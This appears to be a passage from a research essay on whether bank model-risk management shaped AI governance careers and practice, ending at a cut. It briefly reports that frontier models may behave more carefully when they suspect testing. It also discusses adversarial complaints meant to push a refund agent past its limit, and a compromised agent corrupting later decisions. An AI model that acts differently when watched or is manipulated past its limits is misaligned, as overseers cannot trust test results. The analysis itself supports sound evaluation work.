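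In *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, Cohere, a developer that sells AI models to businesses, describes its Responsible Machine Learning team. Fuelle and Sentinella (2025) wrote the report for the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, together with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Cohere's team combines specialists in safety modelling, AI security and data preparation with legal, policy, product and compliance staff. Its technical experts help to write industry guidance through NIST and two security groups, the Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP, so the outside ties Cohere mentions are mostly to cybersecurity. Cohere doesn't say where its compliance staff worked before, so they may or may not have come from banks.

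### What 4.46 million job adverts measure

In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) used 72 AI-related skill terms to identify 4,457,851 US job adverts from 2018 to 2023. The adverts came from Lightcast, which gathers them from more than 65,000 websites. The researchers then drew up 58 governance terms, using earlier studies, expert review and suggestions from GPT-4, and found that 367,439 of the adverts matched, or about 8%. A separate search with 30 AI ethics terms found 388,107 adverts, some of which also matched the governance list.

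Demand for AI ethics and governance skills held up better than demand for AI staff in general. The number of AI job adverts nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023. Over the same five years, the share that mentioned ethics and governance skills rose from around 6% to around 10%.

The finance and insurance industry had the highest share of job adverts asking for AI governance skills, followed closely by the information sector, then manufacturing and professional services. Among occupations, financial specialists had the highest share, followed by financial risk specialists, computer systems managers, statisticians and data scientists, who all had similar shares. This looks at first like good evidence that AI governance grew out of bank risk management.

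Wiese and colleagues also wanted to know which skills distinguish AI governance jobs from other jobs. Raw counts are little help, because employers ask for some skills, such as communication, in every kind of job. So they used the location quotient, which economists normally use to measure how concentrated an industry is in one region:

LQ = (k ÷ n) ÷ (P ÷ N)

Here n is the number of AI governance adverts, and k is the number of those that list a particular skill. N is the number of all adverts, about 39 million in 2023, and P is the number of those that list the skill. In the worked example, which uses AI ethics adverts, a skill appears in 4% of the specialist adverts and 1% of all adverts, so the quotient is 4. A quotient above 1 means that the skill is more common in the specialist adverts than in adverts overall.

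Governance adverts scored highly on regulatory, legal and data skills and on managerial skills such as leadership and operations. They scored lower than ethics adverts on scientific and technical skills. This mix would suit a privacy office just as well as a model risk team. Even "Regulation and Legal Compliance", the category that sounds most like banking, includes knowledge of data privacy laws.

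### Why finance came first

Part of the result comes from the search's governance terms, which included "compliance" and "risk management", phrases banks use all the time. If a bank advertises for a data scientist to build fraud models and lists risk management among the skills, the advert counts as AI governance, even if the person hired never checks anyone else's model.

The same problem affects the location quotients more severely, because a skill used as a search term is bound to look typical of the jobs found with it. If a fifth of the governance adverts got into the sample because they mentioned risk management, and only one advert in fifty mentions it across the whole economy, the quotient for risk management would be at least 10, however little the skill had to do with overseeing AI.

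The search terms probably don't fully explain finance's lead. Finance also came first in the ethics sample, where the published examples of search terms include fairness, transparency, bias and privacy but not compliance or risk management. Dropping those two terms from the governance search would show whether finance still leads there. Outsiders cannot run this check because the contract with Lightcast prevents Wiese and colleagues from publishing their full list of terms.

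Wiese and colleagues ranked industries by dividing governance adverts by all adverts, including those for cashiers and drivers, so an industry that hires many AI staff will rank highly even if its AI jobs are no more likely to involve governance. Suppose two industries each post 10,000 adverts, of which 500 are for AI jobs in the first and 100 in the second. If a tenth of the AI adverts in each mention governance, the first industry scores 0.5% and the second 0.1%. The real figures are about this small. As an example of growth over five years, the researchers give a rise from about 0.25% of adverts to 0.5%.

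Many of the jobs are also only partly about governance. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that a data scientist or risk manager in their sample might spend much of the week on it or very little, and that their method does not fully separate specialists from people only loosely connected to the field. The finance and insurance category includes both banks and insurers, and insurers' actuaries have their own modelling tradition.

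Even without these problems, the adverts could not show that anyone left a bank. An advert placed by a bank is evidence of demand inside finance. Strong demand there could keep banking-trained people in banks, because a bank that needs more AI governance staff has a reason to pay its validators to stay. The bank might also recruit from technology companies, which would bring people into banking.

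The adverts show that by 2023 finance employed, or at least wanted, many people who combined AI with compliance or risk work. That makes it more plausible that other industries recruited such people from finance, but it doesn't establish that they did. The data also stop in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act and before most large companies had much generative AI to govern.

### Who is in charge depends on who answers the survey

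Fuelle and Sentinella used the IAPP's spring 2024 survey. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories replied, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. The table shows which function had primary responsibility for that work and which other functions respondents expected to become more involved.

| Function | Has primary responsibility | Will become more involved |
|---|---|---|
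| Privacy | 22% | 57% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% |
| IT | 17% | 52% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% |
| Security | 5% | 53% |
| Risk management | 4% | 40% |

Risk management led AI governance at only about twenty organisations, but a large minority of respondents expected it to do more, and a quarter expected the same of internal audit. A bank might also see it this way, with risk staff checking work that somebody else owns, although a privacy office that leads AI governance is itself a kind of overseer.

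The most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel in 23% of organisations, but to the chief risk officer in only 4%. About a third of that 4% had more than 80,000 employees, compared with 11% of the whole sample. Some of them may be banks, but the report does not break down its results by industry.

The low figure for risk management doesn't mean that few banking-trained people work in AI governance. Someone who spent ten years in a bank's compliance department would fit easily into "legal and compliance" or "ethics and compliance", which together lead AI governance at 28% of organisations. The survey recorded which department was responsible, and a department's name is a poor guide to its staff's earlier careers.

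A larger problem is that the IAPP mostly surveys privacy professionals. Ashley Casovan, its managing director for AI governance, said in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that this "introduces a little bias", but maintained that privacy teams really are taking on the work. The bias may be larger than she suggests, since *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) found that at least 77% of the 1,600 or more people who answered the IAPP's pay survey held one of its certificates. The IAPP again drew respondents from its own members for its next governance survey, in spring 2025 (*Organizational Digital Governance Report*, IAPP, 2025).

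A survey of security chiefs gives a different picture. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports answers from 514 chief information security officers to questions from IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. The most common owner of AI governance varied with the size of the company:

| Annual revenue | Most common owner | Security chief's share |
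|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | Security chief, 26% | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | Chief information officer, 38% | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | 7% |

Averaged over all respondents, the security chief was in charge at about 18% of companies. In the IAPP's survey, the security function led at 5%. Some of the difference may be due to the roughly two years between the surveys, and some to the wording, since one covered executives and the other functions. But we would also expect a difference like this if people notice their own department's work more than other departments' work. A survey by an association of risk managers would presumably find more risk managers in charge.

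In both surveys, responsibility for AI governance is scattered. In every size group, 15% to 19% of the security chiefs said that no single executive was accountable for it. Companies have been quicker to fill narrower roles. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports that 65% of large organisations have a head of AI security. At the largest companies, AI governance is now most likely to belong to a chief AI officer, a title too new to suggest any particular career background.

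Fuelle and Sentinella go further and recommend putting privacy or ethics and compliance in charge of AI governance. They cite the finding that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU AI Act where privacy was in charge, and 74% where ethics and compliance was, against 52% overall and 36% where IT was. Confidence is a weak measure of competence, though, especially in spring 2024, before the Act was in force. Privacy staff are also generally confident about their own programmes. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), nine out of ten respondents were at least somewhat confident in theirs.

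### How privacy teams got there first

The seven company case studies in Fuelle and Sentinella's report help explain how AI governance ended up with the teams that run it. Mastercard's is the most interesting, because its programme grew out of the privacy and data strategy teams even though the company's close work with banks and long experience of financial regulation made it a likely place for bank-style risk management to take the lead. Those teams had worked together on complying with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and saw early that AI would need rules too. The company combined their work into a single programme in 2022.

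In Mastercard's account, the AI team screens new projects as part of the company's wider risk framework, and a council of senior leaders reviews any that might be high-risk. But the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair that council.

IBM similarly put its Chief Privacy Office in charge of responsible AI, and the office adapted a system it had built to track privacy assessments and GDPR compliance. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department spotted the legal problems with machine learning as early as 2018 and brought in IT. TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, relied on its Data & Trust Office, which already dealt with data ethics and privacy.

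Chance also affected which department took on AI governance. At Randstad, the programme gradually moved from IT towards privacy and compliance after a chief technology officer left. Fuelle and Sentinella say the legal and data protection department became responsible because it had been the first to raise AI with senior management. Privacy teams elsewhere were well placed to raise the subject early because, under the GDPR, they already had staff, forms and a reason to ask every department what it did with data. Many companies added questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments.

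Most companies outside finance had no model risk team that could have raised the subject. They would have had to hire banking-trained people, and they did little hiring of any kind. Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next year, and the average estimate was 9.8 additional people. Yet only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional. Fuelle and Sentinella describe companies first giving the work to existing employees and later bringing in senior managers, often with experience in privacy or another branch of digital governance.

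This is the strongest reason to doubt that bank staff moved in large numbers, at least up to 2024, though it doesn't rule out a few in influential posts. The seven companies also chose to share their stories with a privacy association, and similar studies from a bank regulator's conference would surely feature other departments.

Privacy staff have a financial reason to take on AI work. Kanthasamy and Jones found that median annual pay was $123,000 for respondents working only in privacy and $169,700 for those working in both privacy and AI governance. People who combined the two may have been more senior to begin with, so the gap may overstate what a privacy officer would gain by adding AI to the job. It is still large enough to attract existing privacy staff.

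Even so, the IAPP report's conclusion says that AI's particular risks require knowledge of computer science and of model risk management, a field of bank expertise. The IAPP is a privacy association with no professional reason to flatter model validators, so the remark is more telling than it would be from a bank. The foreword, however, says that companies are learning from privacy and cybersecurity, and does not mention banking.

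### Certificates and job descriptions

Professional associations are trying to define the new job, and each has an interest in the result. The IAPP offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. Heather Domin, who runs responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech and holds the certificate, says in the IAPP's report that it helps candidates stand out, whether they come from law, compliance or project management. GARP, an association for risk managers, also offers a certificate on AI.

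A certificate is weak evidence about careers because it records what someone studied, not where they worked. Certificates may even help banking methods spread without people moving from banks. A privacy lawyer who learns about independent validation for an exam can take the idea to an employer that has never hired anyone from a bank.

For the IAPP's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, Casovan and colleagues combined public job profiles collected from January to July 2026 with four years of IAPP surveys. They sorted AI governance work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Risk and assurance roughly match a bank's second and third lines of defence. However, the template for the job descriptions came from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the World Anti-Doping Agency's professional standards were another model.

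Casovan told AdExchanger that companies are bringing assurance teams into AI work, and that nobody is sure how to train accountants and internal auditors to review an AI system. Bank auditors have had to judge the work of model validators since 2011, which would make them attractive recruits. But every large company has internal auditors, so employers may again prefer to train their own.

### The data that would settle the question

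Career histories are missing. Wiese and colleagues call for studies of career paths, and they leave open how far skills in privacy, compliance or risk management carry over to AI governance. A good study would start with people who now work in AI governance outside finance and trace their earlier employers.

Their location quotient would also work for careers. The researcher would find the share of AI governance staff outside finance who are banking-trained, then divide it by the same share among people in comparable jobs outside finance, such as privacy, security and audit. If 6% of the AI governance staff and 2% of the comparison group were banking-trained, the quotient would be 3, and banks would be supplying three times as many people as one would expect. Without the comparison, it would be unclear whether 6% was high or low. The same calculation for former privacy and cybersecurity staff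 would show how banking compares with those fields as a source of AI governance staff.

Wiese and colleagues point out that most of the workers in their sample would not have a title like "AI Governance Lead", so a search by job title would miss them. The researcher would need to select people by their duties, and to separate those who spend most of their time on AI governance from those who fill in a form twice a year. The researcher should also consider seniority, because one former head of model risk who designs a company's whole review process may matter more than ten analysts who follow it.

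When someone worked at a bank matters for a similar reason. Someone who left a bank in 2005 never worked under SR 11-7, and someone who joined one in 2022 may have learned about AI governance and model risk management at the same time. The researcher would also need to count advisers like Hall separately.

People rewrite their online profiles, which are the obvious source for career histories. A validator who tested credit scores in 2014 may now describe that job as AI governance because employers search for the phrase. A study that relied on these profiles would then find many AI governance staff in banks long before anyone used the term. Payroll records, or copies of the profiles saved at the time, would be better evidence of what those people did.

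## How trained professions set company norms: interviews and field studies

Complete career histories would show who moved from a bank into AI governance, but not whether they changed anything once they arrived. A company might hire former validators and ignore them, or run its reviews much as a bank does without ever having hired one. Sociologists have long studied how a profession's habits spread through companies. Researchers have also interviewed bank risk managers and technology workers about their influence at work, though almost always in separate studies.

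### How companies come to resemble one another

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three reasons why organisations in the same field end up so alike. The first is coercion, by the law or by other organisations that a company depends on. The second is imitation, since managers who are unsure what to do tend to copy a company that looks successful. The third, which they called normative, matters most for the claim about bankers. People with the same training and professional associations tend to see problems in the same way, so companies that hire them get similar solutions even if no law requires it and nobody sets out to copy a rival.

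In a passage quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), DiMaggio and Powell attributed the spread of certain structures more to imitation than to "any concrete evidence that the adopted models enhance efficiency". By the same reasoning, if many AI companies keep a model inventory, that is little evidence that inventories catch errors.

A hypothetical software company hires a former bank validator, who is used to having a written list of models. At first the validator gets one by asking engineers for a favour. Later the validator's requests are replaced by a template, which engineers eventually have to fill in before any product can launch. Internal auditors start checking that the forms are complete. New engineers learn the routine in their first week, and after a few years hardly anyone remembers where it came from. When an engineer leaves for a competitor, they take the template with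 them.

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) studied AI ethics staff who were partway through this process at technology companies. The staff began with personal relationships and tried to turn them into release procedures, required documents and reusable tools. Earlier research cited in the paper found that AI teams took a shortcut by adding their own questions to the company's existing privacy review. This only works where a review already exists, which gives an advantage to the profession that set it up.

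Professions also compete for work. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that they fight over jurisdiction, meaning the accepted right to handle a certain kind of problem. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) summarises his view that to win these fights, a profession needs abstract knowledge that lets it redescribe a new problem as one of its own, as medicine did with alcoholism and obesity. In his view, a licence or an ethics code is not enough, since beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes.

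A validator sees a chatbot as a model that needs validation, a privacy lawyer sees it as a system that processes personal data and needs an impact assessment, and a security engineer sees it as something to attack. Privacy professionals seem to be doing well in the competition to govern chatbots. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of US job postings, found that employers often add AI governance duties to existing privacy roles, although dedicated jobs also exist. It is harder for validators to claim responsibility for chatbots because banking supervisors left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance.

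### The precedent of equal opportunity

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but didn't tell employers how to comply. In *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), the sociologist Frank Dobbin describes how personnel managers responded with tools their profession already had, including written job descriptions, formal rules for promotion, and grievance procedures like those unions had negotiated. Personnel managers presented these tools as protection against lawsuits, and many employers adopted them before any court had said they would help.

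Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, and colleagues studied a sample of about a thousand federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated having these procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the procedures worked. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court gave employers a new defence against some sexual harassment claims. An employer could show that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. This gave companies without a complaints procedure a strong reason to set one up.

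The sequence began with a vague law and ended with judges accepting the profession's own way of complying with it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) cite Edelman's work as a warning and suspect that the same may already be happening with AI. Colorado's original AI Act, since repealed, would have shortened the sequence by giving NIST's framework legal weight before any judge had considered whether following it prevents harm. If another state did the same, bank methods would gain legal standing along with the rest of NIST's advice.

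However, the precedent fits privacy officers better than bankers. Large employers already had personnel departments in 1964. Similarly, large companies already had privacy teams when generative AI arrived, but few had model validators. The problem Edelman described also occurs in privacy. Ahlawat and colleagues report that the legal scholar Ari Waldman found that technology companies produced extensive documents and procedures while giving consumers weak protection.

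### Bank risk managers disagree about numbers

Mikes's fieldwork suggests that bankers do not bring a single risk culture with them. She conducted 75 interviews at two large banks between 2001 and 2005, then 53 at five others between 2006 and 2010. She gave the first two banks the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank. Goethebank lent her an office in its central risk department, where she could watch staff at work and join informal meetings. *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* (2009) contains her first comparison of the two banks.

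Risk managers at Fraser Bank judged their progress by how much of the bank's risk their models covered. They estimated the losses from each kind of risk and combined the estimates into a figure called economic capital, roughly the money a bank needs to survive a very bad year. The bank used this figure to judge how well each business had done and to set pay. Over time the risk managers extended the method to risks that many people would call unmeasurable, including tax and computer failures.

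Goethebank calculated economic capital too, but its managers treated the figure as a sign of which way risk was moving. Its chief risk officer thought the big risks lay in questions such as whether the bank had the right strategy. The risk committees of its insurance business spent 15 to 30 minutes on statistical analyses and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics that nobody could quantify. The director of operational risk, who had spent much of his career in operations, thought any estimate of operational losses would turn out to be wrong when something happened. He collected reports of actual losses from the business units and used them for post-mortems.

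Mikes calls these attitudes quantitative enthusiasm and quantitative scepticism. Three of the five later banks were closer to Fraser and two to Goethebank. The difference affected what risk managers felt responsible for. At one of the enthusiastic banks, which had lost heavily in the financial crisis, the director of risk methods said it had not been his job even to suggest the strategic decisions that might have avoided the losses. At one of the sceptical banks, where risk officers had to approve each large loan, the deputy chief risk officer recalled turning down a sugar company with excellent accounts because it depended on government subsidies. The subsidies later ended and the company failed. People tend to remember the loans they were right to refuse, so the story is better evidence of how the officer worked than of how well the method performed.

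Even at Fraser, risk managers did not automatically gain authority by producing numbers. When the economic capital team calculated that the bank's fastest-growing business needed much more capital, that business spent two years attacking the method and the motives of the team's head, who eventually left along with the team. The new head came from the same business and worked with a committee that included its representatives. They produced a more conventional method that raised capital requirements for every business, and it passed unanimously. A former banker who has been through a dispute like this may bring useful political skills to an AI company as well as technical ones.

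A risk manager hired from a bank like Fraser might ask a developer for a risk score and a limit, while one from a bank like Goethebank would be more likely to gather people to discuss what could go wrong. But Mikes's interviews ended before SR 11-7, and she concentrated on senior risk officers, not validators. Supervisors may have made US banks more alike since then.

### What a paper trail is good for

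Michael Power, an accounting scholar, is the best-known critic of the idea that more risk management makes organisations safer. *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) argues that organisations favour controls that leave a trail for auditors to check, and that staff start using those controls to protect themselves from blame. Staff can then end up completing the file instead of thinking about the danger it describes. Mikes summarises Power's related argument that risk experts respond to each crisis by measuring more, including things that call for judgement. After the 2008 crisis, Power concluded that banks had ended up managing no risks because they tried to manage all of them.

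Four of Mikes's seven banks resembled his account. The other three resisted the pressure to measure everything, which suggests that the process isn't inevitable. Kaplan and Mikes later defended risk functions more broadly in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, arguing that a good one helps managers overcome their biases and lets a company take on riskier projects than it otherwise could.

A more direct reply to Power is that nobody can challenge a decision without a record of it. If a validator's objection exists only in conversation, no auditor or examiner can ask why the bank overruled it. Field studies in technology companies show the effects of missing records. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an intern on an AI ethics project describes having three bosses in three months and no way to learn from what earlier teams had tried. Deng and colleagues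 describe another field study in which staff had not properly recorded how they chose a model's inputs and measures of success, and people then struggled to interpret its test results or explain its outputs.

Power's critics and supporters may have different kinds of records in mind. One kind shows that staff completed every step on time, and it could be complete but useless. The other shows who objected, what they objected to and what changed as a result. Challengers need this second kind, and it is much harder to fake. Regulators asked banks for both in SR 11-7. An AI company in a hurry will probably copy the first, because it is easier to produce and audit.

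### Deadlines, metrics and the power to delay a launch

Ali and colleagues did one of the earlier field studies of responsible AI, the usual industry name for work on fairness, safety and similar concerns. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom were doing such work or had done it before. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may leave out the most tightly controlled companies.

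Interviewees said their colleagues generally liked the idea of responsible AI, but launches came first. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. The company also measured success by revenue or user numbers, so an employee who delayed a launch could hurt their chances of promotion and have no figure to show the benefit. Ethics staff usually lacked the authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion. Some avoided the word "fairness" and offered to help make a better product.

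Engineers who were given fairness tools wanted to know what score to aim for, and one interviewee recalled them suggesting 80% or 85%. The 80% figure matches the four-fifths rule from hiring, though Ali and colleagues don't say whether anyone had the rule in mind. The engineers may simply have wanted a numerical target.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. One interviewee's team had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to search the company for products to work on. Two arguments persuaded product teams: that a regulator might object, and that a fix would improve quality. Teams tended not to act on concerns that fitted neither argument, which is why the paper's title refers to "minimum viable ethics". Validators in banks also have to persuade people, but they can appeal to the authority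 of the bank examiner.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 interviews with product managers in the United States and an international survey of 303 people. The product managers saw themselves as guardrails, applying standards set by more senior people, whereas most earlier research had described them as gatekeepers who decide what goes ahead. They could protect private data or review their own team's work without special permission, but they needed support from above to carry out audits or delay launches. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely with committed leaders and company principles, though a survey can't show that the leaders caused the difference.

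Ethics staff therefore looked to product managers, who looked to their leaders. The three lines of defence model is meant to prevent this by naming an owner for each risk, and these companies seem to need that part of bank practice most. But naming an owner would not be enough if the owner's bonus still depended on the launch date.

Frimpong (2026) similarly concludes in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that ethics structures at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft remain visible but lose authority under competition. Frimpong relied on company documents, public statements and reports, and did not conduct interviews. All four companies face intense competition, so comparing them cannot show what would happen without it.

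Deng and colleagues provide the fullest picture in their review of 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of these studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The work has nevertheless become more professional. In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and compulsory checklists, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. But practitioners also worry that short deadlines and small teams are turning the work into box-ticking, much as Power would predict.

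Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, one of the companies with the most at stake in how outsiders see this work, though their findings are unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is practitioners' accounts of their own workplaces.

### Former bankers compared with everyone else

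No study seems to have compared responsible-AI staff who came from finance with colleagues who came from elsewhere. Deng and colleagues distinguish practitioners by role, region, industry and company size, but not by previous career. They also point out that researchers have neglected compliance officers, lawyers and procurement staff, as well as frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahlawat and colleagues chose not to recruit from legal and policy teams. If former bank compliance staff work in technology companies, they are probably in the departments that researchers have studied least.

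Neupane and Sharma, consultants who advise financial firms, contrast the discipline of banks with the speed of Silicon Valley, where they say model risk management was an afterthought until recently. They did no fieldwork in either setting.

The evidence from regulated industries gives little reason to assume that people from finance would do better. Deng and colleagues describe a small group of studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise or support to do it. Someone hired from such a firm might know the formal requirements well but have seldom seen a proper test. The studies did not specifically cover bank fair-lending teams, which may be better equipped.

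Technology companies can also develop bank-like practices on their own. Some engineers interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had no data on their users' race or sex, so they compared groups by language, region and postcode. Fair-lending analysts use stand-ins for the same reason. Nothing suggests that the engineers got the idea from a bank, and most people missing the same data would probably think of something similar. The idea of independent review could also come from outside banking. One proposal for algorithm review boards, cited by Deng and colleagues, was inspired by the boards that approve research on human subjects.

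To tell influence from coincidence, a researcher could start by checking whether bank-like practices appear soon after a banking-trained person joins, and less often at similar companies that hired someone else. But a company may hire a model validator because it has already decided to validate its models. Hires that happened partly by chance, such as those made after a bank closed an office in a city with many technology employers, would be more informative.

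Odd details in a company's AI governance are better evidence of banking influence than sensible ones. Any careful company might list its models, but few would independently come up with the phrase "effective challenge", or define a model by its quantitative estimates, as SR 11-7 did, and then apply that definition to a chatbot. An annual review of a system that changes every week would also suggest banking influence.

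Even the unusual details in a company's policy could have come from NIST's Playbook, or from a chatbot that helped to write the policy. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues more generally that organisations increasingly rely on the same few AI models, so their texts may be similar even without other pressures. Drafts from before 2023 would avoid most of this problem, especially if the people who wrote them could still say which documents they consulted.

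Researchers would also need to rule out customers and laws as causes. A software company that sells to banks has to answer their questions about validation, and may build a bank-style process without employing any bankers. The banks would then be influencing it through coercion, in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, rather than through training. Similarly, if a company audits its hiring software because New York City requires it, we can't infer anything about its staff's careers from the audit.

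Mikes's work suggests a sharper test of whether people bring their training to a new employer. If they do, AI companies that hired from banks like Fraser should now have more scores and limits, and those that hired from banks like Goethebank should spend more time discussing scenarios. If both groups have much the same programme, it more likely came from the law, the customers or the work itself.

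## Can a model be checked once and then relied on? Evidence from generative AI

A former bank validator who joins an AI company brings a method developed for credit scores and similar models. In their 2011 guidance, supervisors told banks to keep monitoring and reviewing their models after launch, so the frequent complaint that this method treats an approved model as settled is unfair to the guidance.

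SR 11-7 did assume, more narrowly, that a model behaves much the same from one review to the next and that the cases used to test it resemble the cases it is used on. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, accept that the guidance required ongoing monitoring but argue that it assumed outputs would stay stable between reviews. Sharma (2026), a model risk leader at Citigroup, adds in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that banks expected to use each model for a limited set of purposes and to be able to reconstruct its decisions afterwards.

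Both papers mainly concern systems that keep learning while in use. Some trading systems do retrain every month, but most language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, don't learn from their users' conversations in this way. Their parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A company can still change an agent built on a fixed model by giving it new instructions, documents or tools. But validation is somewhat easier than the critics suggest, because a person usually makes each change and the company can keep track of it.

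### Validating an agent that handles refunds

Suppose the bank from the credit card example rents a language model and builds an agent to handle customer complaints about payments. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the transaction, decides whether to refund up to $200, and writes a reply.

Validators start with conceptual soundness. With the card score, they could find out why the developers had used existing debt as an input. Nobody chose the language model's billions of parameters one by one, and researchers only partly understand what they do. The vendor may also keep its code and training data secret. The agent will explain a refund if asked, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe how it reached the decision.

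Supervisors have relaxed this part of validation even for conventional models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 and suggests that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may sometimes be more practical than a review of the theory. Sharma points out that banks have little guidance on how much explanation a reviewer needs in order to challenge a complex model.

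The validators can still examine the software around the model. They can check that ordinary code enforces the $200 limit, so a customer can't persuade the agent to exceed it, and that the agent can't open accounts unrelated to the complaint. These checks establish the largest refund the agent could wrongly make, though they don't explain the model.

Outcomes analysis works for some of the agent's tasks. If an investigation finds weeks later that a payment the customer called fraudulent was genuine, the bank can compare that finding with the agent's decision. But no record will show whether a reply was clear, or whether the customer understood the deadline for an appeal, so employees have to grade a sample of replies, and they will disagree about some. A second language model could grade the replies more cheaply, but the bank would then have to validate that model too.

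Without grading, the bank may learn about bad advice only when someone complains. In one of Aldridge and Krawciw's case studies, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for bad advice from its chatbot, but most people who get bad advice about a small sum probably don't go to a tribunal.

The consultancy McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* lists several tests that leading banks are adding to the usual statistical ones. For the refund agent, these would mean rewording a complaint to see whether the decision changes, submitting the same complaint repeatedly, and writing complaints designed to trick the agent. Rewording and repetition don't require a recorded right answer, since a refund and a refusal can't both be correct for the same complaint. However, an agent that makes the same mistake every time will pass both.

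### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the validators run the agent on 300 independent test complaints and it makes no serious errors. If its true error rate is p, the probability of 300 clean runs is

(1 − p)^300

If the error rate were 1%, the chance that every test would pass would be about 5%. A higher error rate would make that result even less likely, so the validators can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. When there are no failures, a common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide three by the number of tests.

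If the agent handles 100,000 complaints a day, a 1% error rate means about 1,000 serious errors every day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 300 tests can't rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to ten errors a day, the validators would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. At five minutes per test, grading them would take one employee 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of work.

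The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose the validators write only 30 complaints and run each ten times. If the agent always treats a given complaint the same way, they have 30 independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises to nearly 10%.

More testing doesn't help if the tests differ from real use. Suppose the validators write all their test complaints in clear English, but a tenth of real customers write in another language and the agent makes serious errors on a fifth of those complaints. That is 2,000 serious errors a day, twice the supposed maximum, and a million clean tests in English would not have revealed them. Anthropic has reported that its frontier models often suspect they are being tested, and a model that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is in use.

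Credit scores have a version of this problem, for example when a bank builds a score on branch customers and then uses it for online applicants. But a score has a fixed list of inputs, so validators can compare the two groups on each one, such as debt, income or age. This is harder with free-text complaints, which can differ in ways that nobody thought to measure.

### Vendor updates, new prompts and new tools

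When developers adjust a card score, they document the change and compare the old and new versions before switching. But several groups inside and outside the bank can change the refund agent. The vendor may update the model. A product team may try to make the agent's replies friendlier by adding a sentence to its prompt (its standing instructions), and accidentally make it more generous with refunds. The IT department may connect a tool that lets the agent change a customer's address, which creates a new opportunity for fraud even though the model and the prompt haven't changed.

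Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news using a rented model, which turns text into lists of numbers. If the vendor upgrades that model, the fund has a different strategy from the one it validated. Its returns may shift without setting off any of the fund's alarms, because the data feed, the new model and the software that chooses the trades all work.

A bank can reduce this risk by asking the vendor for notice of updates and by staying on one version while the vendor supports it. When the version changes, the 300 clean tests no longer count, because they were run on a different model. A bank that wants the stricter bound of ten errors a day would need 30,000 new tests after every update.

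Deciding which changes matter is also harder than it was with the card score. Bank staff could usually tell in advance that a new input or a different weight was a material change. With a language model, rewording one sentence of the prompt might affect decisions more than switching to a new version, and the bank can find out only by testing. It therefore needs to run a standard set of tests after every change, with a fuller review if the results change.

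Even careful change control inside one bank doesn't prevent errors that many banks share. Sharma warns that banks' reliance on a few AI vendors makes risk management at individual firms less effective, since a fault in one model could reach all its customers at once. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of two trading agents, crowding into similar trades raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data were synthetic, so the figures don't measure risk in real markets, but the mechanism is plausible, and validators who examined only one agent would miss it.

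Something similar can happen within a bank when one agent passes its work to another. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a Galileo AI finding that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Galileo sells tools for monitoring AI, so it has an interest in reporting alarming numbers. Banks should test the whole chain as well as each agent in it.

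### Inventories, limits and monitoring still work

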